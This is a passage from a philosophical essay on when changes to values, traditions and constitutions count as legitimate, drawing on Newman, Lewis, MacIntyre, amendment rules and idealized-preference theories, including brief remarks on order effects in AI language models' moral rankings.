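7. Chronic vigour: a true development lasts and stays active. A corruption is energetic but brief, and decay is slow but lifeless.

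Newman thought a legitimate development could look very different from the earlier form, as a butterfly does from a grub. He also thought outward continuity could hide a fundamental change, as when Augustus kept the offices of the Roman Republic but ruled as a monarch. Newman didn't trust people's first reactions to a change either. St Peter was shocked when God told him to eat animals that Jewish law called unclean, but Newman thought the faith Peter taught already implied the command. If Newman was right, people can recoil from a change that their own values support.

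Newman used the marks to defend Catholic devotion to Mary. Catholics ask her to intercede for them with her son, and they honour her with feasts and hymns. Protestants objected that this devotion hardly appears in the New Testament and draws people's hearts away from Christ.

In *Application of the Fifth Note of a True Development*, Newman replies that devotion to Mary had early roots. The first Christians believed that God had taken a human body, and they treasured the bones of martyrs, so they already held that matter can carry divine grace. He counts Mary's privileges among the consequences of this belief, which he says Christians had partly worked out before the Council of Nicaea in 325. The same argument covers continuity of principles and logical sequence. The other marks are easy to apply in the same way. Catholics still worship only God and honour Mary as a creature, which preserves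 the type. Newman accepted that incense, candles and votive offerings came from paganism, and he could treat their use at her shrines as assimilation. The devotion was also well over a thousand years old and still flourishing.

The most contested mark was conservative action. *Application of the Sixth Note of a True Development* points out that the Council of Ephesus gave Mary the title "Mother of God" in 431 to protect the belief that her son was God. Newman treated the rest of the dispute as a question of fact. He examined about forty devotional booklets circulating in Rome and found that one set of meditations on Christ's Passion ran 277 pages without naming Mary. He also observed that the churches where people had stopped worshipping Christ as God were Protestant ones that had given up devotion to her.

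Both sides agreed that a development is a corruption if it undermines its own source, so they could investigate whether a particular development did that. But Newman's evidence is weak. A book about the Passion is a poor place to look for excessive devotion to Mary, and those Protestant churches differed from Rome in many other ways that could explain the change in their beliefs.

### Whether the marks can justify whatever happened

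In *The Theory of Development*, an 1847 review of Newman's essay, the Anglican theologian J. B. Mozley argued that an exaggeration can pass all seven of Newman's tests. When a brave man becomes reckless, his courage keeps its type, or basic character, and each step follows naturally from the last. Newman had defined corruption as the destruction of a type, so his definition left out this kind of excess. He had also asked at what point between one early saint and the next a corruption could have slipped in. Mozley replied that exaggeration is always gradual, and that we can see something has gone too far without finding the step at which it did.

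The theologian David Bentley Hart goes further in *Tradition and Apocalypse* (2022), which *A Usable Future* (Cohen 2024) reviews with some sympathy. Hart thinks Newman's method is circular, a complaint that Genealogies of Modernity's *Tradition is Apocalyptic* sums up as "what happened was correct because it happened". Nearly every development keeps some of the past and drops the rest, so a historian who knows which side won can describe the winners' changes as preserving the past and the losers' as reversing it. He considers the test of vigour worse, since many heresies were brief only because churches and governments suppressed them.

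One of Newman's own examples suggests how flexible the marks are. He believed that Lutheranism had ended in unbelief, which he deplored, but he called this a faithful development of Luther's idea because the change had happened in orderly steps. So in his own opinion, a belief can pass one of his tests and still be false. At best, the marks measure whether people have been faithful to what they started with.

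Newman knew that the marks alone could not settle disputes. In *On the Antecedent Argument in behalf of Developments in Christian Doctrine*, he calls them "instruments rather than warrants of right decisions", and says they are better at answering objections to the Church's decisions than at proving those decisions correct. He concluded that Christians need an infallible authority to decide. But the pope's authority was one of the developments in dispute, so a critic could object that Rome was judging its own case. Newman answered that if God gave people a revelation that would grow, he would probably also give them a judge of its growth. This argument will persuade only people who already accept much of his theology.

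Cohen defends Newman on this point. David Bentley Hart wants Christians to judge their tradition by its final fulfilment, but says very little about what that fulfilment will be and never explains what role church authority should have. His alternative may leave even more to the interpreter than Newman's marks do. A better way to reduce the circularity would be to apply the marks to obscure disputes, using judges who do not know which side won.

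### C. S. Lewis on amending a tradition from within

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that nobody can improve a moral tradition from outside it. He used the Chinese word "Tao" for the morality he thought the great civilizations share, including justice, good faith, and duties to parents, children and strangers. He argued against an "Innovator" who dismisses most of this morality as sentiment but keeps one part, such as a duty to future generations.

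C. S. Lewis argues that the Innovator cannot derive a duty to preserve society from facts alone, because "this will preserve society" gives nobody a reason to act unless society ought to be preserved. Nor can the duty come from instinct, since people's instincts conflict and none of them can settle which should prevail when it is itself one of the competing instincts. The Innovator must therefore have taken the duty from the Tao. But the Tao also contains a duty to parents, and Lewis sees no grounds for keeping one duty and discarding the other.

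C. S. Lewis allows traditional morality to change from within. Confucius taught people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves, and Jesus taught them to do to others what they would want. Lewis calls the move from the first rule to the second a real advance, because someone who rejected the old rule would see no reason to accept the new one, and anyone who accepted the old rule would at once recognize the new one as an extension of the same principle. He regards Nietzsche's ethics as a mere innovation, because people could adopt it only by throwing out the morality that might have given them a reason to adopt it.

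Requiring immediate recognition is a strict form of advance approval, and his own example may not meet the requirement. Many people agree that they must not rob a stranger but deny that they must feed one, and it takes an argument to persuade them otherwise.

Inheriting values together also doesn't mean that people must keep or reject them all. Children may learn arithmetic and superstitions from the same grandmother, and later use some of what she taught them to correct the rest. C. S. Lewis has to allow something similar, because many of the societies he draws on accepted slavery, and abolitionists kept the duty to strangers while rejecting the rights of masters. He could say that abolitionists were insiders because they appealed to principles that slaveholders also professed. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on the reasons reformers give rather than how much of the tradition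 they discard.

C. S. Lewis thinks that only people formed by traditional morality understand it well enough to amend it. This may be true of some subtle matters, but it lets insiders dismiss a critic by calling him an outsider.

### MacIntyre on traditions in crisis

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre held that people always reason from within some tradition but can discover that another is better. He gives his main account in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* explains that a tradition makes progress when its members solve its problems by their own standards. If they can't, it falls into what MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis.

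To end a crisis in their tradition, people need new ideas that solve the problem, explain why the tradition could not solve it before, and preserve some continuity with what its members already believed. Sometimes only a rival tradition can provide the solution and the explanation. People who have learned to think in the rival's terms, almost as native speakers, may then see that it explains their tradition's failure better than they can. MacIntyre thinks that once they judge the rival superior by their own standards, they are rationally bound to admit it.

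Suppose the masters at Arthur's school want above all to produce honest boys, but their records show that the boys lie more every year. The masters cane harder and the lying gets worse. They blame the boys' families, until they learn that the boys' younger brothers are truthful at a nearby Quaker school, which doesn't use the cane. The Quaker teachers explain that frightened boys lie to avoid a beating. The masters can recognize this as a better explanation because they cared about honesty all along, even if accepting it means giving up Arthur's faith in firmness.

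If they cared more about firmness than about honesty, they would not reach that conclusion. They could treat every new lie as a reason for more caning and never admit that they had a problem. MacIntyre's account therefore works best for traditions whose members can recognize failure. Its verdict is also only provisional, because the rival tradition may later face its own crisis.

Members of a tradition can also lose their grasp of the reasons for its rules. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre discusses the Polynesians whom Captain Cook's sailors met in the 1770s. The islanders strictly forbade men and women to eat together, but when the sailors asked why, they could say only that it was taboo. King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819, and MacIntyre takes the ease of this change as a sign that the taboos had already lost their point. This resembles what Newman called decay.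 The change was less easy than MacIntyre suggests, though, since the king's cousin died leading a rebellion against it.

### Rules for changing the rules

Constitutions usually describe permitted change more precisely than religious traditions do. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which govern behavior, from secondary rules, which are about other rules. An amendment rule is a secondary rule about how people may change the constitution, so it is the legal counterpart of a higher-order value about change.

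Most amendment rules limit how a constitution can be changed, but not what the changes can be. In the United States, for example, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and it takes effect once three-quarters of the states ratify it. With very few exceptions, an amendment can have any content. This shows great trust in the procedure, and that trust can be misplaced.

Germany's Weimar constitution let a two-thirds majority of parliament amend any part of it. In March 1933, parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The Nazis had by then arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers filled the corridors. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Lawyers still dispute whether the act was valid, but its appearance of legality made it easier for judges and civil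 servants to go along with the dictatorship.

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 therefore also restricts what amendments may change. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and commits Germany to human rights. Article 20 establishes a democratic, federal and social state, in which all power comes from the people and the law binds the government. The clause was not expected to stop a coup, but it was meant to ensure that nobody could again dismantle democracy and claim to be following the constitution.

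It is hard to say exactly what Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law to let the security services tap people's telephones without ever telling them, and to let a body chosen by parliament review the taps in place of a court. In 1970, about twenty years after Article 79(3) was adopted, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority thought the article barred parliament from abandoning the principles it protects but let parliament modify how they applied. The three dissenters thought secret surveillance with no access to a court violated both human dignity and the rule of law.

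### The basic structure of India's constitution

India's constitution of 1950 contained no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court later limited parliament's power to amend it. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged state laws that would take some of the monastery's land. Parliament had amended the constitution to shield those laws and to establish that it could amend any part, including the fundamental rights. In April 1973 thirteen judges ruled, by seven votes to six, that parliament could amend any part but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure".

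The judges wrote eleven opinions and did not agree on what the basic structure contains. Chief Justice Sikri included democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers. Justice Khanna, whose vote decided the case, held that the right to property was not part of the basic structure. The Court struck down a provision that would have kept judges from reviewing certain laws, but it upheld the amendment that shielded Kerala's land reforms, which left the monastery's property open to reform.

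Parliament tried to remove the limit in 1976, during a state of emergency in which Indira Gandhi's government had jailed many of its opponents. It amended the constitution to say that its amending power had no limits. The Supreme Court struck down this clause in the Minerva Mills case of 1980. It reasoned that a limited amending power is itself part of the basic structure, so parliament cannot use that power to remove its limits.

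### Using an amendment rule to amend itself

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought there was a logical difficulty whenever people use an amendment rule to change that same rule, even for a harmless purpose. Suppose a constitution requires three-quarters of the states to approve an amendment, and the states decide to lower the requirement to two-thirds. The argument for the new rule's validity seems to be:

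1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states approve it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have approved the rule that an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds approve it.
3. So an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because an amendment with 70% support is valid under one and invalid under the other. Ross thought it absurd that a rule could authorize another rule inconsistent with it. Yet countries do amend their amendment rules, and people generally accept the results as law.

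Ross proposed in 1969 that the authority must come from a deeper, unwritten rule. Roughly, it requires people to obey the authority that the present amendment rule sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on. The two written rules are then successive applications of a rule that never changes, and the contradiction disappears. But Ross has to accept a rule that nobody enacted and nobody can amend. A similar rule for values would require each generation to accept whatever standard the last one handed on. It would have permitted every step of the decline in care for the sick, because it doesn't limit how far the standard can move.

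H. L. A. Hart had offered a simpler solution in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964). He held that the old rule applies until people replace it, and the new rule applies from then on. The two conflict no more than "the shop closes at five" conflicts with "from Monday, the shop closes at six". This seems the natural way to understand a change of rules. Ross could reply that "until people replace it" does not appear in the old rule, so Hart also relies on something unwritten.

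Suber (1990) argues in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* that a new rule can be valid even if we cannot deduce it from the old one. He develops H. L. A. Hart's view that law ultimately rests on acceptance. On this view, a new amendment rule is law if officials and citizens accept it in the right way, even if deriving it from the old rule involves a contradiction that would invalidate a proof.

Suber's answer explains how self-amendment can be lawful, but it relies on acceptance after the event, and German officials accepted the Enabling Act too. People who want to know whether the old order permitted a change, not just whether the new order recognizes it, still need to look at the old rules.

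Suber also invented a game called Nomic, in which players move by proposing changes to the rules. Some rules start as "immutable", but the players can vote unanimously to make one mutable and then change it by the ordinary procedure. Germany's parliament might try the same manoeuvre, repealing Article 79(3) and then amending Article 1, because Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects. Most German constitutional lawyers reply that the clause must implicitly protect itself, since otherwise it would be useless. But Article 146 provides that the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether that constitution would have to keep the protected core.

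### Protecting principles or outcomes

An unamendable rule can protect a particular outcome or a general principle. The United States Constitution protected an outcome when it barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861, hoping to prevent civil war, Congress proposed another amendment, which would have permanently barred any amendment giving it power over slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If the states had adopted the 1861 proposal, later generations who obeyed it could not have abolished slavery in this way.

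A principle leaves more room than a specific rule to correct its authors' mistakes. In 1957 the German constitutional court upheld the punishment of sex between men as consistent with the Basic Law. Germany repealed the last special law on the subject in 1994 without amending the article on dignity. In a 1977 case on life imprisonment, the court acknowledged that judgments about what dignity requires rest on present knowledge and cannot be treated as valid for all time. Newman similarly wrote that doctrines grow while principles are permanent.

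The same openness gives power to whoever interprets the principle. Suber, in *Amendment by Interpretation*, quotes Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws "is truly the Law Giver". Suber adds that judges in effect amend a law when they find an implied exception in it, and they can do this without the majorities that an amendment requires. A court that has the last word on a protected core can also narrow that core. In India, the court decided by a single vote that parliament must respect the constitution's basic structure.

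Authors can leave judges less discretion by naming particular practices instead of broad principles. A permanent ban on torture, for example, would be harder to interpret away than a guarantee of dignity. But the authors may choose the wrong practice to protect, as the congressmen who voted to entrench slavery in 1861 did.

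## What the present would endorse under ideal conditions

The congressmen who voted to entrench slavery in 1861 were in a hurry because seven states had already seceded, and some of them might have voted differently after calmer thought. Many philosophers hold that what people approve of matters less than what they would approve of if they reasoned better.

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Suppose Helen is one of these doctors. Her patient Mr Doyle has a stomach cancer that she cannot cure, and his wife has asked her to call it an ulcer. Helen approves of the lie, but she has never checked her belief that patients who learn the truth give up hope. She has ten minutes to decide, and the lie would spare her a conversation she dreads. Oken suspected that doctors' own feelings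 about cancer influenced their policy more than the clinical experience they cited.

If Helen would stop approving once she knew more and had more time to think, her present approval is a poor standard for judging later doctors who tell patients the truth. An idealization procedure specifies how to improve a person's thinking, and its supporters treat the views that person would then hold as authoritative.

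### Informed desires

Most full-information theories began as accounts of what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains how they developed. The simplest theory says that something is good for me if and only if I desire it. This fails because I may want a drug without knowing what it will do to me in ten years. Henry Sidgwick suggested in the nineteenth century that the desirable is what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. This account starts with the person's present desires and adds an accurate forecast to determine what they would then want.

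In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a way to do this, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at the moments when they matter. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this treatment. If Helen's wish to keep Mr Doyle ignorant faded whenever she recalled patients who had coped well with the truth, the wish would be irrational.

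However, an informed person's desires may not suit the same person when uninformed. In Shemmer's example, a labourer with little education would love difficult mathematics if he had learned enough of it, but that doesn't make a page of equations good for him now. Peter Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want. In Mr Doyle's case, the fully informed self knows that he is dying, so he can no longer enjoy believing in the ulcer, but he can still consider whether he would want the actual Mr Doyle to go on believing in it.

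David Lewis's test of full acquaintance requires less information, because a person can imagine something accurately without knowing every fact about it.

Michael Smith requires more in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His ideal person has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and reasons well, adjusting her desires until they are coherent and unified. Smith then asks what she would want her actual self to do. He expects all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and he thinks that if they didn't, nobody would have reasons of the kind that moral talk assumes. He finds some encouragement in the fact that moral argument tends to produce agreement. But it is hard to rule out the perfectly consistent Caligula, who would still favour torture after any change he approved of, by requiring coherence alone.

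### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) starts from moral judgments instead of desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, most users of the method admit only considered judgments, which are those people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not upset or frightened, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Users then look for general principles that would explain these judgments. If a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible and continue until the two fit. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes someone who holds that lying is always wrong but judges that lying to save a life would not be wrong. She can reach equilibrium by changing either view.

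In narrow reflective equilibrium, people only remove inconsistencies from the judgments they began with. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about people and society. They may have to give up any of their original judgments, and Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically. Ideally they would consider every principle they might plausibly accept and every relevant argument. Nobody can do that, so Rawls compared his theory with a few familiar rivals.

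Even the rule about which judgments to admit can affect the result. Rawls proposed leaving out judgments that people make with little confidence. Knight objects that someone might be certain that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism but less sure about rights such as privacy and public trial. Admitting only the certain judgment may then produce principles that permit almost any violation of those rights.

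### Helen's decision under two procedures

Suppose Helen first tries full information and imagines both futures as accurately as anyone could. If Mr Doyle learns the truth, he will be afraid for most of the three months he has left, but he will also sell the shop at a fair price and make peace with a brother he hasn't spoken to for years. If he believes he has an ulcer, he will spend the spring planning a fishing trip, and his widow will have to sell the shop in a hurry. Helen now has no false beliefs about either future, and she approves of the lie because she still wants him to have that spring.

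Now suppose Helen uses reflective equilibrium. She judges that she should lie to Mr Doyle, and that it is kind to tell a delirious man that his dead wife is on her way. But she also thinks that a lawyer must not hide from a client that his case is hopeless, and that a surgeon would wrong her by hiding from her that she had cancer. She tries the principle that professionals may deceive people to spare them distress, but this would excuse the lawyer and the surgeon. She then tries limiting the principle to people who cannot use the truth. This fits all her judgments except the one about Mr Doyle, who could use the truth to sell his shop and see his brother. She can't find a difference between his case and her own that would justify treating him differently, so she gives up her judgment about him and disapproves of the lie.

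Neither result was inevitable. Helen could have restored consistency by deciding that the surgeon might lie to her too, and a different doctor might have been moved more by the brother than by the fear. But the example shows why the procedures can disagree even if Helen makes no mistake in either. When she imagines a future, the more a part of it moves her, the more it counts. In reflective equilibrium, her verdict on Mr Doyle has to fit her verdicts on other people, whom she may not have imagined. So anyone who wants to know what Helen would approve of under ideal conditions first has to choose a procedure.

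Vivid imagination can also mislead. Allan Gibbard objected to Brandt that an honest official might start taking bribes if he pictured vividly enough what the money would buy. This would hardly show that his honesty had been a mistake.

The usual objection to reflective equilibrium is that bad initial judgments will produce bad principles. Knight discusses a version by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who point out that someone could calmly and confidently judge that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. Knight replies that such a judgment is very unlikely to survive the arguments that wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider. He adds that the scientific method isn't guaranteed to correct every unreasonable belief either. For example, studying fruit flies may not help someone who believes they have a religious duty to ignore evidence about the origin of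 fruit flies. This is a fair defence of the method as the best available, but it is less reassuring about Arthur, the headmaster who thinks judgment improves as it grows firmer. Arguments influence the result only if the person finds them convincing, and Arthur would dismiss the arguments against caning as soft.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why idealize?* (2005), Enoch argues that people who think things are valuable only because of our attitudes seem to have no reason to improve those attitudes first. He compares attitudes to a watch. Cleaning a watch and charging its battery make it more reliable, because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading somehow *made* it that time, whatever it showed would be correct and there would be no point in cleaning it.

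Defenders of idealizing could say that it gives more plausible answers, since nobody wants to conclude that a harmful drug is good for whoever craves it. But Enoch thinks a theory needs some further rationale, or its supporters are just adjusting it to fit answers they already believe. Defenders could also point out that people who are unsure what is good for them try to learn more. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume there are independent values to discover. He concedes that his argument is weaker against someone who accepts that people assume this but proposes to replace the ordinary idea of value with a new one.

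Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. Suppose a company wants to know which ice cream a taster likes best. It has her rinse her mouth between flavours, varies the order, and checks that she is equally hungry each time. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and nobody needs to know in advance which one she ought to prefer. The independent fact she has to get right is what the ice cream tastes like, not how valuable it is. Similarly, someone who wants to marry his high-school sweetheart and has no idea how badly they would get on wants a marriage he has imagined. Sobel thinks this gives people who believe that desires create value a good reason to prefer informed desires.

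Enoch also argues that if a person's good has to suit them, it should depend on what they actually want. Sobel replies that people regularly ask locals to recommend a restaurant they would like, and don't feel that the answer imposes an alien taste on them. Enoch defends his challenge in a reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems right about information, but it supports only part of what most procedures include. It explains why Helen should know what Mr Doyle's last months would be like, but not why she should also be calm, more sympathetic than she is, or consistent in what she says about doctors and lawyers. A person can understand someone else's fear perfectly and not care about it. Those who want these further improvements need another reason for them, which may have to come from the higher-order values people already hold.

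### One mind and many lives

Several critics doubt that anyone could have full information in the required sense. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that a person can represent the same fact in different ways, and that each may affect her desires differently. Helen might think of "three difficult months" or of ninety nights on which Mr Doyle lies awake, and neither is the only accurate description.

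Sobel argued in 1994 that some experiences change one another when the same person has them. For example, someone who wants to compare all the first kisses they might have had can experience only one of them as a first kiss. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* describes the two main solutions he considers. The ideal judge might live through the possible lives one after another, but her memories would affect how the later ones felt. Or she might forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts at different times might conflict.

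Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995 about lives that require different characters. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts the choice between licorice and peach ice cream with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness. The same person can taste both ice creams, but most people would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life from the inside. A judge who could be both sorts of person would be so changeable that she might have no character of her own from which to prefer one life to the other.

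Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments work only against theories that require a person to know *everything* about her options. A theory could instead require only that she know everything she can. The LessWrong post also reports a reply by Anton Tupa, who thinks a judge could assess a life accurately without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is roughly right. Such a ranking may not settle close cases, but people can reasonably judge some lives better than others without being able to rank them all.

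These replies seem enough to defend a modest version of the procedure. Helen can learn something from twenty patients who knew they were dying without living every possible life. But the modest version has less authority, because a person who knows only part of what there is to know might change her mind on learning the rest.

### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny machines like mirrors. The machines are computing something the actual Joe has no concept of. When he asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. The actual Joe could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him very seriously that choosing the puppies would be a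 terrible mistake.

On the view Carlsmith is examining, the idealized self's attitudes make things valuable for the actual self. Galaxy Joe isn't seeing independent facts about value more clearly, so the actual Joe can only ask whether the process that produced galaxy Joe deserves his trust, not whether galaxy Joe has got the values right. Carlsmith suggests applying the same idea to a dog. Few people deciding whether to put down their dog would think the answer depended on what the dog would want with a brain the size of a galaxy, and it isn't obvious why humans are different.

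Rosati had already raised a version of this problem. Norlin illustrates it with a tactless woman who tells her friends their faults. Her ideal adviser would have to feel what the friends feel and might therefore want her to stop, but a woman with no empathy may not care what such an adviser wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman has always wanted to be kinder, the adviser is telling her how to become what she wants to be. This reply works for her only if she has that ideal, and it may not help the actual Joe, who has no ideal about the mirrors.

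Shemmer requires that someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see why the adviser's advice makes sense. Advice that fails this test is an imposition. Suppose a man's fully informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual man to convert too. The actual man seems entitled to refuse. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent instead would be circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the adviser's wishes are supposed to define what is good for him. With Shemmer's requirement, the theory may no longer match what people ordinarily mean by a good life, and Shemmer thinks that either the theory or those intuitions must be given up.

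Carlsmith responds by treating the idealized selves as advisers rather than authorities. He says he often imagines a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere and watch anything for as long as it likes, but who is no smarter than he is. He trusts this ghost more than galaxy Joe partly because he can understand it. In his view, he must still decide whether to follow what he would want under any given set of conditions. Helen could take the same attitude to a version of herself who had spent a year sitting with dying patients. That version's verdict would give her a strong reason to reconsider the lie, but it would not be correct by definition.

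### The order of learning

A doctor who reads two independent trials of a drug should end up equally confident that it works whichever she reads first, because each trial multiplies her odds by a fixed amount. A person's values, however, may depend on the order of her experiences. Carlsmith points out that even if she eventually reads every book and has every relevant experience, the first ones may change how she responds to the rest.

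Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much weight Helen gives to honesty when it conflicts with comfort, and she starts at 50. A memoir by a patient whose doctors deceived him moves any reader halfway from their current position to 100. A memoir by a woman whose husband died happily ignorant moves any reader halfway to 0. Reading the patient's memoir first takes Helen from 50 to 75 and then to 37.5. Reading the widow's first takes her to 25 and then to 62.5. She gets the same information in either order, but the first order leaves her giving honesty less weight than she did at the start, and the second leaves her giving it more.

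Rereading doesn't solve the problem. If Helen keeps alternating between the books, she will end up swinging between about 33 and 67. Her starting point no longer matters, but which book she read last still does. A defender of full information could say that an ideal Helen would keep both books equally in mind, so neither would be last. This helps if the most recent book moves her only because it is fresh, but less if the first book has changed her, for example by making the second one seem sentimental.

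Some effects of order are plainly noise. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), researchers gave AI language models the same moral trade-offs in opposite orders. In 26 of 30 sets, the order alone changed the resulting ranking of moral principles or made the answers fail a test of consistency. In one set, a principle that the model Grok had ranked first fell to second from last. The researchers note that people show similar reversals. Nobody learns anything from the order in such cases, so a good procedure should cancel its effect, as the ice-cream company does by varying the order of the flavours. It is harder to say what a procedure should do when someone has reasons for her final view but would have found different reasons convincing if she had read the books in a different order.

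Perhaps most orders of learning would lead to similar values. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he thinks that what nearly all of them reject can be a mistake for him even if they disagree about much else. We could then say that V0 approves of a change under ideal conditions only if it would do so after learning in any reasonable order. This rule is cautious, and V0 may have no view under it about many changes, including Helen's.

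### From a person to a generation

A generation is not a single person who can be informed, so one option is to idealize each member separately and count the results. Suppose that in 1961, 60 people in a group of 100 approved of lying to dying patients, and that 15 of them would have changed their minds with full information. If nobody moved the other way, 55 would then have disapproved, and the idealized majority would have opposed what the actual majority approved. But the answer also depends on whom the procedure consults, as it did in Tom's town. A group of only doctors might never discover what it is like, as a patient, to suspect that everyone in the room is lying.

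Another option is to idealize the discussion instead of the people. Daniels's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003) describes a form of the method in which people look for agreement together. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends the wide version for deciding which moral principles AI language models should follow, partly because developers' initial judgments may be culturally and historically skewed. A discussion can correct for one person's narrow experience, but it introduces new sources of error. If everyone at the meeting defers to the doctors, more discussion may only spread the doctors' view.

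A generation has an advantage over a single ideal judge because it includes both sympathetic and obtuse people, and no one person can live as both. These people can tell one another what their lives are like. This only partly eases the problem Rosati and Sobel raised, because hearing about a life is different from living it, and someone still has to compare the lives.

Later generations differ from earlier ones in their circumstances as well as in what they have learned, so their views don't reliably show what earlier generations would endorse under better conditions. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues put Oken's questions to doctors at a university hospital in Rochester, New York, and 97% preferred to tell patients that they had cancer. Some of these doctors had probably learned things that would have changed Helen's mind. But treatment had also improved, so cancer was less often fatal,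 and the law increasingly required patients' informed consent to treatment. A doctor with the same values as Helen might have told the truth in 1979 because her circumstances were different.

The doctors of 1979 had not chosen the order in which they learned things, either. In 1972 newspapers revealed that government doctors in Alabama had watched syphilis progress in hundreds of black men for forty years without telling them what they had or giving them treatment that could have cured them. After that, it was harder to see a doctor's kindly lie as a private matter between doctor and patient. If doctors had read about Alabama only after settling their views on whether to tell patients they had cancer, they might have drawn a narrower lesson about medical experiments.

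## The regress of standards for choosing a standard

When Helen imagined both of Mr Doyle's possible futures, she approved of lying to him about his cancer, but when she made her judgments about lying consistent, she disapproved. To know which answer counts, she needs a standard for choosing between the two procedures. She might say that a doctor should trust whichever procedure makes her treat patients as she would want to be treated, which favours consistency. A colleague might say that a doctor should trust whichever procedure brings her closest to what the patient will feel, which favours imagination. Helen now needs a way to choose between these two standards.

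Helen can respond to this regress in three ways. She may keep appealing to new standards and never reach an answer. She may return to a standard she has already used, which then supports itself. Or she may stop at a standard that she cannot defend by appealing to another, and her colleague can ask why she stopped there.

People can check Enoch's watch against the correct time. Carlsmith points out that they can't check a procedure this way if a person's idealized attitudes are what make things valuable for that person, because the procedure's result is then right by definition. Even moral realists, who believe in independent facts about value, would need to know some of those facts before they could use them to test a procedure.

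Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too must decide whether an idealized self who has read everything should have read this book. He would call its effect brainwashing now but insight after reading it. Distrusting any influence that would work whatever its content, such as an orator who could persuade him of anything, would not rule out the novel, because it works through what it says. That rule would also cast doubt on people's love for their home towns, which is hardly a delusion even though the same process would have attached them equally well to some other town.

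Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure: without reference to anyone's attitudes, by the person's actual attitudes, or by the attitudes the person would have if idealized.

### A procedure independent of anyone's attitudes

Full information is the most promising candidate, because it prevents mistakes about means, such as reaching for the yellow box when it is empty. But that is enough only if a person's values are already settled. Helen knows what will happen to Mr Doyle in either case, but she has difficulty choosing because she cares about both his peace of mind and his right to the truth.

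One could also argue that a fully informed person has all the information the world can provide, so they have no reason to put off deciding. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this argument but also doubts. Some people would rather keep a comforting belief than learn the truth, and a procedure that informs them anyway imposes a value they do not share. A fully informed self may be as strange as galaxy Joe, and its values may depend on the order in which it learned things. If facts alone cannot determine what a person should want, knowing all of them will not resolve a conflict between two things the person wants.

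A procedure therefore needs rules for resolving such conflicts. In reflective equilibrium, for example, someone has to decide how much a principle's simplicity should count against a strong judgment about a case. Preferring simple theories makes sense in physics because it helps people find the truth, but on the view Carlsmith is examining, ethics has no independent truth to find. This weakens the case for a suggestion he discusses, that we should borrow whatever balance works in subjects such as physics, where people can check their results. Similarly, if a person's idealized self is a large number of copies who debate and vote, someone has to choose the voting rules. Carlsmith also asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?", as would Tom's cousin, who trusts first impressions more than reflection.

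So a procedure can resolve Helen's conflict only if it includes value judgments as well as facts, and somebody must defend those judgments.

### The procedure a person already trusts

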